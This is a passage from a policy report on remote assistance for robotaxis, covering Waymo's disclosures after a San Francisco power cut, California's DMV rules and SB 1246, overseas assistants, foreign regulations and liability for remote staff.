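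All these calculations depend on how often vehicles request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey. His office argues that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public needs the figure to judge the risks. It considers Tesla's refusal especially worrying because Tesla's operators can also drive the cars.

The senator's report does not include the companies' reasons. In a related dispute, Waymo cited trade secrets when regulators asked how many of its cars had stalled in the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops but maintained that such data are generally confidential.

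Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a total, because a competitor would learn very little from it about how the software works. Waymo has a better objection to the commission's count, which includes a stop if the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says nobody can be certain of this without an expert review of each case. A count of requests has a similar flaw, because a cautious company whose cars request help even when uncertainty is slight would look worse than one whose cars proceed anyway. If regulators or customers judged companies on that number alone, companies could improve it most easily by making their cars request help less often.

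Waiting times are harder to misread. Each month, a company could publish how long the slowest 1% of requests waited and how many agents were on duty at the time. These figures would show whether there were enough agents to answer the requests, without revealing what the requests were about. San Francisco has asked for similar data on the number, duration and location of stops, and wants the commission to reject the industry's confidentiality claims. Location matters to the city because a two-minute stop outside a fire station can do more harm than an hour-long stop in a side street.

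## What the law requires of each role

Companies in the United States can keep their request counts private partly because no federal standard covers remote assistance. The federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers, but a person who assists a car from a control room doesn't fit either category. California has started to fill this gap. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The governor then signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September.

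### Thirty seconds to answer the phone

A company that runs driverless cars in California must keep a free telephone line open to the emergency services whenever one of its cars is on a public road. California DMV rules require staff to answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link so that an officer or firefighter beside it can reach somebody just as quickly.

Under this limit, dispatchers who called Waymo 31 times during the San Francisco power cut would have spent at most about 16 minutes on hold in total, instead of over an hour. The rule makes no exception for surges in calls, so companies have to staff the line for their busiest periods.

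Whoever answers the call must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. Nobody can have this for one of several thousand cars before the caller has identified it, so in practice the rule probably means that the person can bring up the car's position and cameras quickly. Somebody on the remote staff, not necessarily the person who answers, must also be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the rules, includes customer service and dispatching in remote support, as well as advice and driving.

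Emergency officials can also send a company a geofencing message, which is an instruction to keep its cars out of an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, so a robotaxi blocked in by fire engines could receive the order immediately and still be there half an hour later. The message is more useful for cars that have not arrived yet.

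The testing rules apply these emergency duties only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The same package of regulations also allows heavier driverless trucks in the state, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Remote staff for these trucks must still follow instructions from emergency crews, but the 30-second limit does not apply to them.

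Until July 2028, no state law requires a company to send anyone to the scene. Conklin, who lobbies for California's cities, argues in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) that this can leave local emergency crews to deal with the vehicle themselves.

### A permit to drive, a licence to advise

The California DMV has separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. These apply to test vehicles and, under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, to vehicles in regular service.

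| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | A personal permit from the DMV | None |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years, with any endorsement the vehicle needs | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point; not at fault in an injury crash; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No rule |
| Training | Certified for each driving task | Certified for each type of request |
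| Fatigue | The company must assess the risk and explain how it will reduce it | No rule |
| Power to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |

The lack of a fatigue rule for assistants is hard to justify. A tired assistant can give a wrong answer as easily as a tired driver can make a steering error, and an assistant may deal with far more vehicles in a shift than a driver does.

The rules also require that an assistant be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there, although the industry's own guidance does not expect assistants to use this power. Assistants have no duty to watch for a reason to stop the vehicle. During a police stop, neither an assistant nor a remote driver may move the vehicle unless an officer directs it. This provision does not cover who may release the vehicle after other stops.

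The DMV sets no supervision ratio. A company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many agents it needs. Under the January draft, its safety case must also include the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and the assistant, with evidence that the operation can tolerate them. The DMV can therefore see figures that Tesla and Aurora did not give Senator Edward Markey, but it has no limit to compare them with.

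### What SB 1246 adds in 2028

CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the official digest of the law, which mostly concerns the people at the scene, called local incident technicians. From 1 July 2028, a company must dispatch a technician immediately when it learns of a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official or a 911 centre asks for one.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight in The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the triggers include a vehicle that cannot move, blocks traffic or emergency access, creates a hazard or needs help on site. The technician must be able to work with emergency crews and drive the vehicle away or tow it.

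In the fire-station example, the company would have to send the technician at once, without waiting for remote help to fail. The number of trips depends on how the state interprets "incident". If each of the 1,593 stops that Waymo counted in the power cut had qualified as an incident, technicians would have made about 26 unnecessary trips for every necessary one.

The law sets no deadline for the technician to arrive, but it tells the DMV to adopt guidelines on reasonable times by 1 July 2028. The technicians' duties begin the same day, so companies may have little time to hire staff to meet the guidelines. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized an earlier version of the bill for requiring a response within ten minutes regardless of the car's location or traffic.

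Under the June version of SB 1246, technicians had to work for either the company itself or a contractor with at least 50 technicians. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, called the threshold "seemingly arbitrary" because a small towing firm nearby might clear the road sooner. The objection is fair, although a larger contractor's staff would probably know the vehicles better.

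In a fleetwide failure, the company must immediately tell local authorities the location and condition of its vehicles, and send technicians to those it cannot recover remotely. The committee worried that the June definition was so broad that a fault in several cars could trigger a notice, and dispatchers might receive too many notices. Missing a warning about a hundred stalled cars seems worse than sending too many notices, but a threshold based on how many vehicles stop in one area would reduce both risks.

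Companies must also maintain enough communications capacity for "the maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperations sessions". This requirement may have little effect, because a company with bandwidth for 500 sessions but only 70 agents can still handle only 70 sessions at a time. In the power cut, the agents fell behind, and there is no evidence that bandwidth was the reason.

If a commercial vehicle has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off and keep it still. Neutral matters most for a vehicle like Tesla's Cybercab, because a few firefighters could then push it aside. But the car has to receive the command first, so this would not help if the network were down.

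### The thirty-minute penalty

City and county lawyers will be able to sue when a vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A violation is not a crime, but it carries a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle, payable to the city or county.

Thirty minutes is a long time in an emergency. The Waymo car at the shooting in Austin and the invented taxi at the fire station would both have been far below the limit. Even the car that blocked an ambulance during the power cut may not have reached it, since the two calls about that car came 27 minutes apart.

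The maximum penalty is also small compared with the cost of staff. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes 8,760 paid hours a year. At an assumed $20 an hour, that costs about $175,000, more than 17 times the maximum penalty. A company that cared only about the fines would probably hire too few technicians.

Publicity may be more effective. Companies must send the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times, obstructions, crashes and fleetwide failures, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. Residents could then see how long technicians take to arrive, which Waymo did not disclose after the fireworks on 4 July. The digest does not list the number of requests for remote advice among the required records.

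### The advisers whom the final law leaves out

SB 1246 requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a driving licence of the right class that is valid in California. The digest does not extend this rule to remote assistants.

The earlier March version of the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) would have applied the location and licence rules to assistants as well, and required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty, while Waymo has about 70. As the queueing example showed, that ratio was far too strict for staff who only answer requests.

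Reason Foundation was right to object that the bill treated advising and driving alike, but the compromise does not address much of the complaint behind the bill. The bill's author, Senator Dave Cortese, said that remote operators did not need a California licence and were each responsible for dozens of vehicles. The people who cover dozens of vehicles are assistants, and the final law does not change where they may work or which licence they need.

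The DMV's rules require an assistant to hold a valid driving licence but do not specify where it must be issued. Companies must record the jurisdiction that issued it, which suggests that the DMV expects licences from several places. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore continue to advise cars in California.

The boundary between advising and driving now also determines where remote staff may work. The DMV's January draft defines a remote driver as a person who does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A company that wanted overseas staff to move stuck cars would have a reason to design its controls as a "prompt" instead of a steering wheel. Waymo's 2 mph tool is close to that boundary, but Waymo gives it only to agents in the United States.

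### Staff in the Philippines

Waymo revealed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, about 8,500 miles away according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey then found that half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and that these staff hold local rather than US driving licences. None of the other six companies uses assistants abroad. Aurora, for example, says in a letter published by Markey's office that all its specialists are employees in the United States.

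The senator's office objects that a longer connection adds delay, that foreign laws may protect the data less well, and that someone who has never passed an American driving test may not know the local rules. Waymo answers that its assistants do not drive and that the ADS can reject their advice.

The extra delay matters little for advice. The objection about local knowledge is stronger, because an ADS may be unable to check the judgement it requested.

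A licence is only a rough test of that knowledge, though. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so a rule on location would not have prevented the error. Nobody has disclosed whether that agent held an American licence. Motional employs a few assistants who have no licence because of a physical disability, and they may still know the rules. Requiring assistants to pass an exam on the traffic law of each place they cover would address the objection more directly.

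The security argument applies whether or not assistants hold licences. They see live video from public streets and can influence where cars go, so it matters which country's courts and police have authority over the control room. The senator's report cites no breach at Waymo's overseas sites.

Some companies use the location of their remote staff as a selling point. The driverless-lorry company Bot Auto, for example, has promised to keep its remote assistants in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

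### What Washington has proposed

The senator's report calls on policymakers to set safety benchmarks for remote assistance, but no federal agency has done so. NHTSA's July letter on emergency scenes concerned the vehicles' behaviour. In September the US Department of Transportation published AV 5.0, a national strategy in which it promises an early step towards performance standards for automated driving systems. The Legal 500 notes that the strategy creates no binding duties.

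The most relevant bill is H.R. 10033, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in August 2026. It would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and standardised guides for emergency crews, and give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles must support those crews. Holland & Knight thinks it unlikely to advance in this Congress, though lawmakers might include it in a later transport bill. As the firm describes it, the bill would do nationwide part of what California already does, but would not settle the dispute over overseas staff.

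### Other countries' answers

Other jurisdictions divide the work differently, and their rules often concern the company or the vehicle more than the person in the control room.

| Jurisdiction | Roles in law or official guidance | Adviser's qualification | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Remote intervention operator; on-board operator | Left to member states | No general figure |
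| Germany | Technical supervisor; remote driver, under separate rules | Technical qualification and driving licence | "Without delay" |
| France | Intervention operator; supervisor | Authorisation for remote intervention | No general figure |
| Japan | Remote supervisor; on-site staff | Training by the company | Immediately after an accident |
| Great Britain | Licensed operator, which is a company | Left to regulations and licence conditions | Left to regulations and licence conditions |

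The EU regulation, adopted in August 2022, sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. A remote intervention operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes or ask the ADS to stop. Once the vehicle is stationary, the operator may have the ADS move it to a better place at up to 6 km/h (under 4 mph). The ADS must drive throughout. Waymo's 2 mph prompt is similar to this low-speed instruction, but Tesla's remote driving at up to 10 mph would fall outside the role.

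Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for a technical supervisor since 2021. This person can switch off the ADS and approve a manoeuvre, and must contact the passengers after the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. The supervisor responds to signals from the vehicle and does not have to watch it continuously. Under a 2022 ordinance, the supervisor must have an engineering degree or a comparable technician's certificate, although much of the work, such as judging whether a school bus has its lights on, does not call for that training.

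Germany has a separate ordinance for remote driving, and it started a five-year trial on 1 December 2025. The person at the remote controls counts as the vehicle's driver, but the technical supervisor does not.

Under French rules for automated transport services, only authorised people may intervene remotely. They can instruct the ADS to start, change or stop a manoeuvre. The transport ministry's guidance distinguishes this intervention operator from a supervisor, who oversees the whole service. These roles resemble the remote operator and fleet manager that Wolf and colleagues proposed.

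Since April 2023, Japan's traffic law has required a company whose supervisor works remotely to also appoint staff who can go to the vehicle. California's technicians start work five years later. After an accident, the Japanese supervisor must alert the emergency services and send the on-site staff to the vehicle. The supervisor is not the driver, so the law relies on the company's training instead of a driving licence. At Eiheiji, where Japan's first service under these rules opened in 2023, one supervisor watched three small carts.

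Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. A separate "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The operator's duty comes closest to putting the remote monitor's job into law, but it falls on a company, which may decide to meet it mostly with software. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services under permits before then.

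In its 2023 advice on remote driving, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended a ban on driving British vehicles from abroad until international agreements make enforcement possible. Like SB 1246, that advice concerned people who drive.

### Who is liable

If a driverless taxi scrapes a parked van, the legal position may depend on whether the automated driving system followed a remote assistant's advice, a remote driver misjudged the gap, or a technician at the scene turned the wheel too early.

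In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company, is liable in all three cases without proof of fault. The remote driver and the technician count as drivers, so each is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. A technical supervisor who only approved the manoeuvre is not a driver, so the burden of proof falls on the van's owner, who would have to show that the supervisor was at fault.

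In Britain, when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This would normally still apply if a remote operator had only advised the vehicle. Once a person takes over the driving, ordinary driver negligence rules apply, and the person's employer is usually liable too. The Law Commission wanted remote drivers to be protected from liability for things beyond their control, such as a failed connection. This seems right, because the remote driver does not choose the network or the equipment.

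California requires companies to show that they can pay for damage, and those testing vehicles need $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance. This protects the van's owner but doesn't settle whose mistake caused the damage. If a remote driver or technician was negligent, their employer would normally be liable. If an assistant gave bad advice, the owner could blame the assistant, the software that accepted the advice, or both, and would need the company's records to establish which was at fault.

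Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the industry relies on assistants while denying that they have any role in safety, and that this leaves nobody accountable. He is right about individuals, but the company would find it harder to escape responsibility because it built or operates the car and arranged for the assistant's help. However, the DMV lets assistants work for contractors, which gives the company another party to blame.

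California's rules on traffic offences also leave a gap for remotely driven cars. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when its vehicle breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode. If a remote assistant's wrong answer led a car to pass a school bus illegally in Los Angeles, the company would receive the notice. It is less clear what would happen if a remote driver committed the same offence. Under the DMV's January definitions, a vehicle is in autonomous mode when the technology drives it and in conventional mode when a person in the driver's seat does. A remotely driven car fits neither definition, although police could presumably treat the remote driver as an ordinary driver.

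The same definitions do not cover some of the people who supervise vehicles. A remote assistant must be able to give the vehicle revised goals or tasks. A remote monitor with only a stop button cannot do that and does not steer, so the monitor appears to be neither an assistant nor a driver. The same is true of an on-site follower with a stop button in a chase car. The DMV requires companies to monitor every driverless test vehicle and its communication link continuously, but it does not require a person to do the monitoring. Its licence and training rules for remote staff cover only drivers and assistants.
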